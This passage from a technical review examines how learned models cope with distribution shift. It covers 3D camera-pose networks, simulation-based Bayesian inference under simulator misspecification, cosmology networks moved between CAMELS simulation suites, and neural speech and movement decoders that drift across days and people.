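where the 3 × 3 matrix F depends on the relative pose and the lenses. A point in one image thus restricts its match in the other to a line. None of the three models had F as a training target.

Bratulić and colleagues trained a small network on the outputs of each layer to predict F. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the predictions became accurate abruptly around layers 12 to 14. VGGT's attention heads began to link matching points in the two images slightly earlier, from about layer 10. In DUSt3R, both changes occurred earlier in the decoder.

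A model may not use F even if F can be extracted from one of its layers, so the researchers tested this by switching off the heads that matched points best. Disabling four heads in one layer of VGGT made its predicted geometry much worse, while disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. This is good evidence that the models rely on point matches to compute poses, although the same heads may also have other functions.

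Other tests showed that VGGT uses more than geometry. When the researchers covered parts of an object in one image, about half of the attention heads that had matched those parts still matched them to the correct hidden location. VGGT's geometric error hardly changed, whereas two conventional matching methods did much worse. Inferring hidden content in this way helps when the inference is correct, but the two images can't confirm that it is.

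Repeated objects gave a similar result. When identical objects stood in a circle under uneven lighting, VGGT could use the lighting to tell them apart, and did better than conventional methods. When the lighting was also symmetrical, this was true aliasing, and every method failed.

The models therefore match points where they can and use learned expectations where the images leave gaps. When photographs don't overlap at all, the models can rely only on those expectations, which may explain why the results for such photographs varied so much with the type of scene.

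### Broader data or better training objectives?

Newer models may generalise better because they train on more varied data, or because their training objectives enforce more geometry. VGGT-Ω, the best-performing model in the viewpoint test, differs from VGGT in both respects. It trained on far more labelled data, as well as on unlabelled video, and its training samples can include images that overlap only slightly. One of its losses also uses the predicted cameras to place the predicted depths in 3D, so the two have to be consistent. VGGT predicts them separately, and Pi3X's public training code leaves a comparable loss switched off. Li, Gao and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, but note that data diversity alone cannot be established as the cause, because VGGT and the original Pi3 had already trained on outdoor images.

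GeLoc3r provides a cleaner test of the training objective because Li, Lee and Fan started every model from the same pretrained weights. They scored each model by how often, and by how much, its errors fell below 5 degrees. On indoor scenes from ScanNet, the model with ordinary pose training scored 19.4. Adding a loss that compares image features at the points the predicted pose should align raised the score to 20.3. Adding a second loss, which compares the predicted pose with one from a geometric solver, raised it to 22.4.

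GeLoc3r's advantage over Reloc3r was less clear in unfamiliar scenes. GeLoc3r reduced the average position error across five Cambridge scenes from 0.55 to 0.51 metres, but its rotation error on 7-Scenes was slightly higher, at 1.09 degrees compared with 1.02. Its largest gain, from 34.9 to 40.5, came on CO3Dv2, one of its training datasets. The geometric losses also require true depth maps and features from MASt3R, so they add information as well as a new objective.

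The experiment on non-overlapping photographs favours the data explanation. Zhang, Tung and colleagues used a simple rotation loss that did not check 3D consistency, and errors still fell by more than half, so suitable training pairs may have mattered more than an elaborate objective. But they introduced the new pairs and the new loss together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and almost all the improvement was in rotation.

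Separating the two explanations would require training one architecture on both narrow and broad data, each with and without the geometric losses. None of these works reports such an experiment. Pi3X's complete training set is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot determine how broad the data were or be sure which test scenes were new to the model.

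## What happens when the training simulator differs from reality?

Networks that estimate camera positions can learn from real photographs because software can work out where each camera stood. Researchers in many sciences have no such labels. They can't look up the matter density of the universe or the speed at which a person gathers evidence for a decision, so they train networks on simulations in which they set the hidden state themselves. The network then learns the simulator's version of the observation process, including its mistakes.

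### How neural posterior estimation works

Neural posterior estimation, the most common method of this kind, has five steps:

1. Draw a hidden state z from the prior p(z).
2. Run the simulator with that z to produce an observation x, and repeat both steps many thousands of times.
3. Pass each x through a summary network h, which compresses it into a short list of numbers, and pass that list to a second network, which outputs a probability density q(z|h(x)).
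4. Train both networks together by maximum likelihood, so that q gives a high density to the z that produced each x.
5. Put a real observation through the trained networks and draw samples from the resulting density.

Step 4 minimises the average

E[−log q(z|h(x))], with z drawn from p(z) and x from p(x|z).

The ideal objective described earlier, from which Schmitt and colleagues derive this one, looks almost the same:

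E[−log q(z|h(x))], with x drawn from p*(x) and z from p(z|x).

Here p*(x) is the distribution of real observations. The simulated pairs in step 4 also follow p(z|x), so the only difference is the distribution of x. This difference leads to the arbitrary answers discussed earlier.

But p(z|x) is the simulator's posterior in both objectives, so even a network that met the ideal objective perfectly would give wrong answers if the simulator was wrong.

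### Comparing networks with the simulator's exact posterior

Reaction times provide a realistic test of how far a network's answers can stray from the simulator's posterior. In the drift-diffusion model of choices between two options, evidence accumulates as a random walk with a steady drift until it reaches a threshold. The reaction time is the duration of that walk plus a fixed "non-decision" time. Schmitt and colleagues inferred five hidden states from simulated reaction times: a drift and a threshold for each of two experimental conditions, and the non-decision time. They then replaced 10% of the reaction times with kinds of response that the network's training simulator did not include: slow responses, as if the person's mind had wandered, fast guesses, or a mixture of both.

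For each case they compared the network's posterior with one from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which uses the same drift-diffusion model but no network. The table shows the distance between the two posteriors, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Reaction times | Median distance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.56 |
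| Slow responses | 0.55 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 1.44 to 3.40 |
| Slow and fast | 1.90 | 0.83 to 3.18 |

With clean data, the network's posterior matched the exact one almost perfectly. The two disagreed considerably in an example with slow responses, but slow responses were the mildest problem overall, and their interval overlaps the one for clean data. Fast guesses did far more damage, probably because no reaction time in the model can be shorter than the non-decision time. A few very fast guesses therefore force the exact posterior towards a much shorter non-decision time, an adjustment the network never had to make in training.

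Since MCMC also assumes that no one guesses or daydreams, these distances measure the network's departure from its own model, not from the truth.

*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) includes a case simple enough to work through by hand. The hidden state z has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The simulator draws 100 readings with mean z and variance 1, and the network receives their average and standard deviation. For the "real" data, Cannon and colleagues added noise to each reading. When this noise had a standard deviation of 2, neural posterior estimation and a related method that learns the likelihood placed z in entirely separate regions.

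The exact posterior under the simulator hardly changes, because it depends on the readings only through their average. Their spread carries no information about z when the model fixes their variance at 1. In training, the spread was always close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. In the noisy data it is about 2.24, more than 17 standard deviations away. The network has to ignore this larger spread, but it was not trained to do so, because the training data contained no spreads near that size.

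Schmitt and colleagues' Gaussian experiment fits this explanation. The task was to infer two means, so two summary numbers were enough. When the noise in the data differed from the simulator's, a network with two summaries still estimated the means fairly well, while one with four made larger errors. The extra summaries probably picked up the spread of the data. However, with only two summaries, the detector they were testing missed the change in noise.

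Computing the posterior exactly does not fully solve the problem in Cannon and colleagues' example. The simulator's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, but with the extra noise the average of 100 readings differs from z by about 0.22. A 95% interval from the exact posterior would therefore contain the true z only about 62% of the time.

In the full benchmark, Cannon and colleagues altered 50 simulated observations from each of three models, at four increasing strengths. The models were the Gaussian model, a model of financial returns, to which they added a burst of volatility, and a five-parameter model, whose data they made noisier than the model assumed. As the changes grew, the networks generally became more overconfident, and networks trained with different random seeds differed more from one another. Averaging several networks helped in most settings but not all. Sharpness-aware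 minimisation, a training method designed to find stable solutions, helped neural posterior estimation on the Gaussian task but not on the five-parameter one.

Approximate Bayesian computation, a much older method, often did better. In its simplest form, it runs the simulator many times (here 100,000) and keeps the hidden states whose outputs came closest to the observation (here the nearest 1%). Its estimates were cautious at every strength on the Gaussian task and only slightly overconfident at the highest strength on the five-parameter task, but it failed on the financial task. It has no learned function to extrapolate, and it returns states that the simulator used, however strange the observation.

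Larger gaps can make the inferred state itself badly wrong. Schmitt and colleagues also used an image generator as a simulator and inferred 20 numbers describing the style of a handwritten digit. They trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, where its typical error was 0.11. The error rose to 0.42 for more extreme styles of the same digits (a prior shift) and to between 0.75 and 0.99 for the digits 5 to 9. Giving the network the digit's identity as an input did not fix this, and the error on extreme styles was then 0.90.

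### Moving from one simulated universe to another

Cosmologists can test a network on a different simulator from the one it was trained on. The CAMELS project was built for such tests, with separate suites of simulations that model galaxy formation in different ways. Cosmologists cannot compare the network's output with an exact posterior, because nobody can write down the probability of a map under a simulation of gas, stars and black holes.

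The total-matter networks of Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues inferred σ8 as well as the matter density Ωm. σ8 measures how strongly matter clumps within spheres of a standard size. The table gives the average relative errors within and between the IllustrisTNG (TNG) and SIMBA suites. The last row gives the error from always guessing the middle of the simulated range, assuming the true values are spread evenly over it.

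| Trained on | Tested on | Error in Ωm | Error in σ8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNG | TNG | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| TNG | SIMBA | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| SIMBA | SIMBA | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| SIMBA | TNG | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| Middle of the range | any | 44% | 13% |

Changing suites made almost no difference to either quantity. The last row also shows that the maps determine σ8 less well than its small percentages suggest. The error in σ8 is about a fifth of the baseline's, while the error in Ωm is less than a tenth of the baseline's.

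This was surprising because the networks use fine detail, where the suites should disagree most. A separate network that received only the power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clusters at each scale, could infer Ωm only to within 20% and learned nothing useful about σ8. When Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues blurred the maps and retrained, the networks became less certain, so the original networks must have used the smallest features. They also tested the original network on maps with shuffled pixels and maps with the same mass everywhere, and it failed on both. Those failures are weaker evidence about what the network uses, because such maps are far out-of-distribution.

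In *The CAMELS project*, Ni, Genel and colleagues (2023) added a third suite, ASTRID, in which black holes disturb the surrounding gas less. They tested the network trained on TNG on 15 maps from each suite. It inferred Ωm correctly in all three, but its estimates of σ8 were biased on ASTRID and, in a similar way, on Magneticum, a fourth set of simulations.

The ASTRID maps looked more like the TNG maps than the SIMBA maps did, so visual similarity was a poor guide to whether the network would transfer. Ni and colleagues suspect that the network relied on some complex feature, possibly a numerical artefact, that TNG and SIMBA share.

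The success with Ωm deserves some caution, because every universe in this test had Ωm = 0.3 and σ8 = 0.8, the middle of the training ranges. A network that ignored the maps and always returned the middle values would have got both right. The earlier test on SIMBA used many values of Ωm, so the network was probably not ignoring the maps, but the ASTRID test alone cannot show that its estimates would follow Ωm across that suite. The bias in σ8 is clearer evidence, because the network's estimates moved away from the middle value even though it was correct.

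Networks trained on maps of gas temperature did not transfer even between the first two suites. Those trained on TNG did badly on SIMBA and vice versa, especially for σ8. The suites differ most in how supernovae and black holes heat the gas, which directly affects its temperature, whereas gravity shapes most of the total matter.

### Does broader training close the gap?

One response is to train on more than one simulator. Ni and colleagues trained a network on gas-temperature maps from both TNG and SIMBA. It did well on both suites, and on ASTRID, which it had not trained on, it did better than a network trained on either suite alone. It seems to have learned some features that the suites share, because a network that only identified each map as TNG or SIMBA and applied the matching rule should have done no better on ASTRID than the two separate networks. Its results on ASTRID were still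 much worse than on TNG and SIMBA, particularly for σ8.

Another response is to train on one simulator with more varied settings. Ni and colleagues report that networks trained on ASTRID's galaxies transferred better than those trained on other suites. One group found this using galaxy clustering, and another reached a similar conclusion using the properties of individual galaxies. The proposed reason is that the number of galaxies of each mass varies more across ASTRID's settings than across those of TNG or SIMBA, and for smaller galaxies ASTRID's range contains both of theirs. A network trained on ASTRID would then mostly be interpolating when applied to TNG, whereas one trained on TNG would have to extrapolate to ASTRID.

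Broader coverage is a plausible explanation for ASTRID's advantage, but these comparisons do not isolate it because ASTRID also differs from the other suites in its code and physics. A cleaner test would be to limit the ASTRID training set to simulations whose galaxies resemble those in TNG and see whether the advantage disappears. Which suite has the broadest coverage also depends on the quantity being compared. ASTRID has the broadest range of galaxy masses, but a newer version of TNG that varies 28 settings instead of 6 has a broader range of black hole masses than ASTRID.

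That 28-setting version shows that breadth can reduce accuracy. With total-matter maps, the error in Ωm was 3.0%, about the same as the 3.4% with 6 settings, but the error in σ8 rose from 2.4% to 6.0%, almost half the baseline of 13%. Some of that increase may come from spreading about a thousand simulations over many more dimensions, but some is probably real uncertainty that the narrower simulations left out by keeping 22 settings fixed. Ni and colleagues tested this network only on the same type of simulation, so the experiment did not measure whether the extra breadth helps on other data.

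### What should a robust method estimate?

Before correcting a network, a researcher has to decide what the correct answer would be. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, distinguish three possible targets:

- the posterior of the assumed model, given the data exactly as observed
- the posterior of the assumed model, given data from which unmodelled noise or contamination has been removed
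- the posterior under a prior adjusted to fit the data.

If 10% of the reaction times are fast guesses, the first target treats them as genuine responses, so they shift the estimates. A psychologist would usually want the second target. But if the participants are faster than the prior allowed for, removing the surprising responses would remove the evidence that the prior is wrong.

Self-consistency losses, a type of robust training loss, aim at the first target. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio

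p(z) p(x|z) / p(z|x) = p(x)

has the same value for every z. The method that Mishra and colleagues proposed puts the network's density in place of p(z|x) and penalises any variation in this ratio on real observations, which need no labels. This can correct arbitrary answers far from the training data, but it assumes that the model's own posterior is worth having. If the simulator's noise is too small, a perfectly self-consistent network will still be overconfident. When nobody can calculate p(x|z), the method also needs a second network to approximate it, and that network may be just as unreliable on unusual data.

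### Learning the simulator's errors

An error model assumes that the simulator produces x and that an error distribution p(x_obs|x) then turns x into the observation x_obs. The simplest version adds noise of a form chosen in advance to the training simulations. This works only if the noise resembles the actual discrepancy between simulator and reality.

In *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022), Ward, Cannon and colleagues used an error model to "denoise" each observation before passing it to the network. The inferred error also indicates which part of the data the simulator fails to reproduce. The method performed well on artificially altered data where ordinary neural posterior estimation was erratic, but it needs a new MCMC run for every observation and so loses the main advantage of amortised inference.

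*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) keeps that advantage by learning one error model from many real observations. The method first trains a network to approximate the simulator's p(x|z). It then fits an error model and a posterior network together, choosing the errors that make the real observations most probable. Finally, it fixes the error model, adds errors drawn from it to simulated data and continues training the posterior network on this data. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and their size either stays the same everywhere (the global version) or varies with z (the local version).

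The Gaussian sensor from earlier shows when this can work. The hidden state z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor returns x = z + ε with noise variance 0.25. Suppose we fit a global error model to unlimited unlabelled real readings. Training readings have mean 0 and variance 1.25, so the best-fitting error variance is the average squared real reading minus 1.25. The table gives the mean squared error in z before and after this correction, and the lowest error achievable by retraining on correctly labelled data.

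| Change | No correction | Fitted error model | Correct retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain 2 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Sensor adds 3 | 5.96 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Prior mean 3 | 0.56 | 8.15 | 0.20 |

When the only change is extra noise, the error model is exactly right and the correction works as well as retraining. If the gain doubles instead, the correction treats the stronger signal as noise and discards useful information, though it still does better than no correction.

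In the last two rows, the real readings have the same distribution, so in both cases the method fits an error variance of 9 and shrinks each reading to about a tenth of its value. If the sensor has started adding 3, this removes most of the resulting error. If the hidden states really are larger, it multiplies the error by almost 15, and a 95% interval contains the true state only 17% of the time. Letting the error model include a constant offset would correct the faulty sensor completely, but would raise the error in the last row to 9.20.

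O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that any method without labels depends on its assumptions about how the simulator differs from reality. Theirs assumes that the simulator's parameters keep their physical meaning and that the chosen family of errors can describe the corruption.

### Aligning simulated and real data

Unsupervised domain adaptation makes a different assumption, that the useful information in real data looks the same as it does in simulations. It trains on labelled simulations and unlabelled real observations together, and adds a penalty to the usual objective:

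E[−log q(z|h(x))] + λ · d(h(x), h(x_obs))

The distance d measures how much the summaries of simulated data differ, as a group, from the summaries of real data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elsemüller and colleagues tested the MMD and a distance based on a classifier. The classifier is trained to distinguish simulated summaries from real ones, while the summary network is trained to make them indistinguishable. This second approach can be unstable to train and has more settings to tune.

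Cannon and colleagues' example of 100 noisy readings shows why alignment can help. The extra noise greatly changes the spread of the readings but hardly changes the distribution of their averages, because the prior already gives those a standard deviation of 5. The penalty therefore pushes the network to ignore the spread and keep the average, which is the right choice because the average contains all the information about z.

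Now suppose that the noise is as simulated, but the true states are centred on 10 instead of 0. The simulated and real data then have the same spread but different averages, so the penalty falls on the average, which is the only number useful for inferring the state. As λ increases, the network relies less on the average and its answer moves towards the prior, which is wrongly centred on 0.

In benchmarks, Elsemüller and colleagues found that alignment reduced the effects of noise and other phenomena missing from the simulator, but could cause failures when the prior was wrong. In a broader test, they could not reproduce an earlier study's finding, based on a single observation, that alignment with the MMD withstood a change in the prior mean. No value of λ avoids the problem, because raising it strengthens the alignment penalty, which gives more protection against errors in the observation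 process but does more harm under prior shift. A user who does not know which of the two has occurred cannot tell whether to raise or lower λ.

Aligning simulated and real observations is especially awkward in cosmology. A researcher could cut a survey of the sky into thousands of patches to get enough real observations, but all the patches come from one universe with one value of Ωm. The simulations cover a wide range of values, so the simulated and real maps would differ even if the simulator were perfect. Aligning them would penalise the network for using information about Ωm.

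### How the remedies compare

O'Callaghan and colleagues tested most of these remedies on four problems, each with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled real observations, although the "real" data also came from simulators so that the true states were known:

- In the tumour problem, the real data lacked cells in the core of each tumour, where tissue had died.
- In the epidemic problem, 5% of weekend infections appeared in Monday's count instead.
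- In the pendulum problem, the measurement noise was 20% instead of the assumed 5%.
- In the star problem, the spectra came from a stream of stars with few heavy elements, while the training prior described the whole Galaxy. The observation process was correct, so this was a prior shift.

The table shows actual coverage minus stated coverage, averaged over all levels. Zero is ideal, negative values mean overconfidence, and positive values mean the uncertainty regions were too wide. Regions that never contained the true state would give a value of −0.5.

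| Method | Tumour | Epidemic | Pendulum | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural posterior estimation | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| Noise of a fixed form | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| Self-consistency loss | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Alignment with the MMD | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.39 | −0.24 |
| Learned error model, global | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Learned error model, local | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

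Moving 5% of weekend infections to Monday was enough to make the ordinary network's uncertainty estimates almost worthless. Fixed noise worked when it resembled the discrepancy, but failed badly on the star problem. Only the learned error models stayed reasonably close to zero on all four problems.

Good coverage did not always mean better estimates. On the pendulum, the ordinary network's point estimates were more accurate than those of either learned error model, with a standardised error of 0.06 compared with 0.09 and 0.10. The correction mainly widened the intervals there. On the epidemic problem, it improved the estimates as well, and the local version reduced the error from 0.67 to 0.44.

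The self-consistency loss aims to recover the posterior of the assumed model, so its poor coverage is not quite a failure by that standard. The alignment result is harder to reconcile with Elsemüller and colleagues' finding that alignment helps with unmodelled noise. The two studies used different tasks, and alignment depends heavily on λ. O'Callaghan and colleagues used the recommended settings, which may not suit these problems. They were also comparing their own method with its competitors, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

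The method succeeded on the stars, even though an error model made a prior shift much worse in the sensor example. A spectrum with 250 values contains far more information about a star than one noisy reading contains about z, so the prior influences the answer less. The ordinary network also did worse partly because it had few training examples of such stars. One successful case does not show that the method handles prior shift in general.

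O'Callaghan and colleagues report that the method gives stable results with more than about 100 real observations, but poor coverage with very small sets. When the simulator was already correct, the method was slightly underconfident because the fitted errors did not shrink completely to zero. A 2026 review, *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, still describes wrong simulators as a critical challenge for these methods.

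### Discarding what identifies the simulator

Learned error models and alignment both need real observations during training. If several simulators are available, a researcher can instead compare them and keep only what they have in common. This is domain generalisation, which aims to work in new conditions without using any data from them.

Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*, built a network called MIEST that infers Ωm and σ8 from maps of neutral hydrogen. Telescopes such as the Square Kilometre Array will survey this gas, so these maps are closer to real observations than maps of total matter. MIEST compresses each map into a few numbers, from which it infers both parameters. It also learns to remove any information from those numbers that a classifier could use to identify the simulation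 suite. On suites absent from its training, it performed on average about 17% better for Ωm and 38% better for σ8 than a similar network that wasn't trained to remove this information.

The technique resembles alignment but avoids the problem with the prior, because the CAMELS suites cover the same ranges of Ωm and σ8. A summary can therefore contain full information about both parameters without indicating which suite it came from. If one suite had contained mostly dense universes, the matter density would have helped to identify the suite, and training would have pushed the network to discard information about density.

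However, a network can learn to discard only features that differ between its training simulators. If Ni and colleagues are right, the feature that caused the σ8 failure on ASTRID was common to TNG and SIMBA, so training a network to remove the differences between those two suites would not have taught it to discard that feature. Adding ASTRID to the training set would expose the feature, but not an error that all the suites share. Jo and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the range of models in CAMELS includes the real universe.

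## Why do brain-signal decoders lose accuracy across days and people?

Brain-signal decoders lose accuracy because the relation between a user's intentions and the recorded signals keeps changing after training. Training on real recordings avoids a simulation gap but doesn't prevent this change. A decoder can become much less accurate within weeks, even with the same user, electrodes and task. The relation differs even more between people.

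### What the decoder infers

Intracortical decoders, which use electrodes implanted in the cortex, can infer muscle activity or speech as well as movement velocities. For speech, the hidden state is a sequence of phonemes (the sounds that make up words), and a language model turns this sequence into likely sentences.

Speech is harder to label than movement. *ALIGN* (Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. Both tried to say sentences shown on a screen, but their speech was unintelligible, so nobody knows when they attempted each phoneme. Training therefore adds up the probabilities of all the timings that would give the right phoneme sequence.

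### What changes between recordings

Most of the change across days and people is in the observation process. In *SPINT*, Le, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute it to shifting electrodes, changes in the tissue's electrical impedance, and plasticity in the brain. Suppose channel 1 records a neuron that fires for rightward movements, channel 2 records one that fires for leftward movements, and the decoder moves a cursor by subtracting the second rate from the first. If the electrodes shift so that each channel records the other kind of neuron, the cursor moves in the opposite direction to the one intended, although the user's intentions and brain activity have not changed.

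This is an observation shift. A change in impedance is one too, but it may mainly alter the signal's strength, as the changed gain does in the Gaussian sensor example.

A change in the user's strategy can cause an observation shift or a prior shift. Imagining a different gesture to move the cursor causes an observation shift, because each intended cursor movement then produces different neural activity. Intending a different mix of movements or sentences causes a prior shift. Strategy changes are not always harmful. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which users adapted to the decoder and its performance improved. They also warn that changing the delay or accuracy of the feedback can alter neural activity even if the task stays the same.

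Learning has similar effects. *NeuroLens* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 53 daily sessions from a mouse that was learning to report which side of a screen showed a stimulus. The activity patterns for left and right choices became less alike as the mouse improved. The number of recorded neurons fell over the same period, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of learning from changes in the recording.

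### How R² measures accuracy

Most movement studies score decoders with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

Here zᵢ is the true state, ẑᵢ is the decoder's estimate, and z̄ is the average true state in the test data. A perfect decoder has an R² of 1, and one that always outputs z̄ has an R² of 0. R² is negative when a decoder does worse than that constant output, and it has no lower limit because errors can be arbitrarily large.

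Suppose a decoder gets every speed right but turns every movement by an angle θ. If the movements are spread evenly over all directions, then

R² = 2 cos θ − 1

The score is 0.41 for an error of 45 degrees, 0 for 60 degrees, −1 for 90 degrees and −3 for a complete reversal. A decoder with a negative score can still carry information about the movement, since flipping the output of the completely reversed decoder would make it perfect.

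### Aligning new activity with old

Neurons in the motor cortex tend to fire in shared patterns, so a few numbers can summarise the activity of a hundred channels. Latent alignment assumes that these patterns, and their relation to movement, last longer than the set of neurons used to record them. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. On the first day, fit the model x = Cu + noise, where u is a short list of numbers and each row of C gives one channel's part in the shared patterns.
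2. Train a decoder to infer the movement from u instead of x.
3. On a later day, fit a new matrix C′ to the new recordings, chosen so that the new summaries u have the same distribution as the old ones.
4. Apply the old decoder to the new summaries.

The third step can go wrong when several alignments fit equally well. In many experiments, a monkey reaches from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets evenly spaced around a circle. If the summaries form eight equally spaced clusters, rotating them by 90 degrees puts every cluster on top of another. The overall distributions then match perfectly, but the decoder's predicted reaches are all off by 90 degrees, which gives an R² of −1. Real activity is less symmetrical, but this error can still occur.

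Zhao, Peng and colleagues avoid this in *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026) by matching the activity separately for each target. Their method, TCLA, first trains a network to compress one session's activity into a summary, then use that summary to reconstruct the spikes and predict the behaviour. For a new session, it adjusts only the layers that connect the recorded neurons to this network, using a fifth of the session's trials for the adjustment and another fifth for validation. The adjustment requires the target of each trial but not the movement.

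Zhao and colleagues compared TCLA with three methods that align activity without separating the targets. Aligned FA fits a linear summary to each session and rotates one summary onto the other. ADAN uses adversarial training, and NoMAD matches how the summaries change over time. The table shows the results for 1,356 pairs of sessions from the same monkey and 2,134 pairs from different monkeys.

| Method | Same monkey, median R² | Same monkey, negative R² | Different monkey, median R² | Different monkey, negative R² |
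|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCLA | 0.243 | 6.8% | 0.221 | 12.9% |
| NoMAD | −0.354 | 65.6% | −0.701 | 88.9% |
| ADAN | −0.178 | 62.2% | −1.679 | 93.1% |
| Aligned FA | −0.190 | 71.8% | −0.498 | 98.5% |

In transfer between monkeys, TCLA's R² was higher than NoMAD's by a median of 0.867 on the same session pair, higher than ADAN's by 1.888 and higher than Aligned FA's by 0.760. These are large gains, but TCLA's median R² of 0.221 is still poor.

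The 2,134 pairs also come from only six monkeys. Pairings between monkeys L and V account for 1,230 of them, because these monkeys had 15 and 41 recording sessions and Zhao and colleagues tested every combination in both directions. Monkey V also supplied 820 of the 1,356 same-monkey pairs. TCLA's mean R² was only 0.158 on monkey V but above 0.82 on three of the others, so the overall median mostly reflects monkey V's difficult recordings.

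TCLA's accuracy depends heavily on target labels. In a long-term test on seven datasets, its mean R² was 0.476, but this fell to 0.257 when Zhao and colleagues aligned all the activity together instead of separately for each target. That was no better than the 0.265 they got without alignment. Even the unaligned network did better than NoMAD, the best of the three rival methods, which averaged 0.089. TCLA's lead therefore seems to come partly from its initial network and partly from the target labels, which the other methods did not use. During ordinary use, nobody can tell the decoder which target the user has in mind, so the user would have to stop for a short block of prompted movements to provide the labels.

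### The FALCON benchmark

FALCON, short for Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding, is a public benchmark introduced in 2024 that tests decoders on later recording days. Three of its tasks involve movement. In M1, the decoder infers the activity of 16 arm muscles as a monkey grasps objects. In M2, it infers a monkey's finger velocities, and in H1, it infers the intended movements of a person controlling a robotic arm. Developers train decoders on four to six days of recordings, then submit them for scoring on private data from three to seven later days. For M2, developers receive the first 10% of each later session for calibration.

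The table shows mean R² on the later days. Lyu and colleagues report the newest scores, for M2 only.

| Decoder | Data from each new day | M1 | M2 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | none | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| NeuroLens | none | – | 0.16 | – |
| NoMAD | neural activity | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| SPINT | neural activity | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| NeuroLens | neural activity | – | 0.44 | – |
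| APST | labelled trials | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| NDT2 Multi | labelled trials | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NeuroLens | labelled trials | – | 0.53 | – |
| Ensemble of two network types | labelled trials | – | 0.60 | – |
| NDT2 Multi, reference | extra private labels | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

SPINT treats the recorded neurons as an unordered set and infers each neuron's role from its activity in the calibration trials. Le and colleagues randomly removed neurons during training to prepare SPINT for changes in the recorded population. It still scored 0.52 on M1 with only a fifth of the neurons. APST, the decoder by Zhang, Mo and colleagues described earlier, keeps its weights frozen.

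All of these methods still lose accuracy on new days. On M2, SPINT's score fell from 0.59 on the days it had trained on to 0.26 on later days, and APST's fell from 0.64 to 0.42. Labels seem to help less when there is more training data. On M1, which has about five times as much recording time as H1 and six times as much as M2, SPINT did as well without labels as APST did with them.

NeuroLens learns by predicting how its own summary of the activity will develop. Without labels, it scored 0.44 on M2, about the same as APST and NDT2 Multi scored with labels, so earlier methods evidently missed some of the information in unlabelled activity. Small differences mean little, because scores varied between the four test days with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The ensemble beat the reference score on M2 using 10% of each session, while the reference used labels from 60%, so the reference score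 is not an upper limit.

Labels help more after longer gaps. Zhang, Mo and colleagues also tested APST on a monkey 120 to 138 days after its last training session. With 32 labelled trials a day, APST's mean R² was 0.78, compared with 0.40 for a version that used only neural activity. The unlabelled version was also erratic, scoring 0.65 on one day and −0.02 two days later, while APST scored 0.82 and 0.87 on those days. On the last day, APST scored 0.58 and the unlabelled version 0.06.

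### Speech decoders on later days

Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026), in *Decoding the decoder*, tested whether a speech decoder could reuse an earlier day's calibration. Their network has a calibration layer for each recording day, followed by layers that all days share. They trained one version on all 24 days of recordings from a participant with ALS and another on the first 21. Both versions then decoded days 22 to 24 with the calibration layer from day 21.

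Using the old layer changed the phoneme and word error rates by at most about 2 percentage points for the version trained on all 24 days. For the version that had never trained on days 22 to 24, the penalty was about 6 points at first and grew to between 10 and 13. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain this, because Olak and colleagues had already subtracted the average difference between the two versions on earlier days. The old layer was nearly good enough once the shared layers had learned from the later days, which suggests that much of the drift affected the shared layers too. But three days from one participant are too few to estimate how fast accuracy usually declines.

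Adversarial training is meant to make the shared layers insensitive to the recording day. ALIGN, the method of Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues, uses the same kind of competing classifier as the simulator methods described earlier, but trains it to tell labelled sessions from later, unlabelled ones. Training therefore requires recordings from some later sessions, but not their labels. ALIGN also stretches and compresses the training recordings in time to prepare the decoder for changes in speaking speed.

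In one test, ALIGN trained on 12 labelled sessions and unlabelled data from the next four. On the session after those, it got 46.5% of words wrong, compared with 60.0% for a standard decoder of the same type. Most of the benefit came from the adversarial training. Removing it raised the phoneme error rate on the four intermediate sessions from 26.3% to 32.0%, while removing the time-stretching raised it to 27.7%.

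As with simulators, this approach can remove useful information when the prior shifts. Prompted sentences make a large shift unlikely, but in everyday use someone might spend a whole session on one unusual topic.

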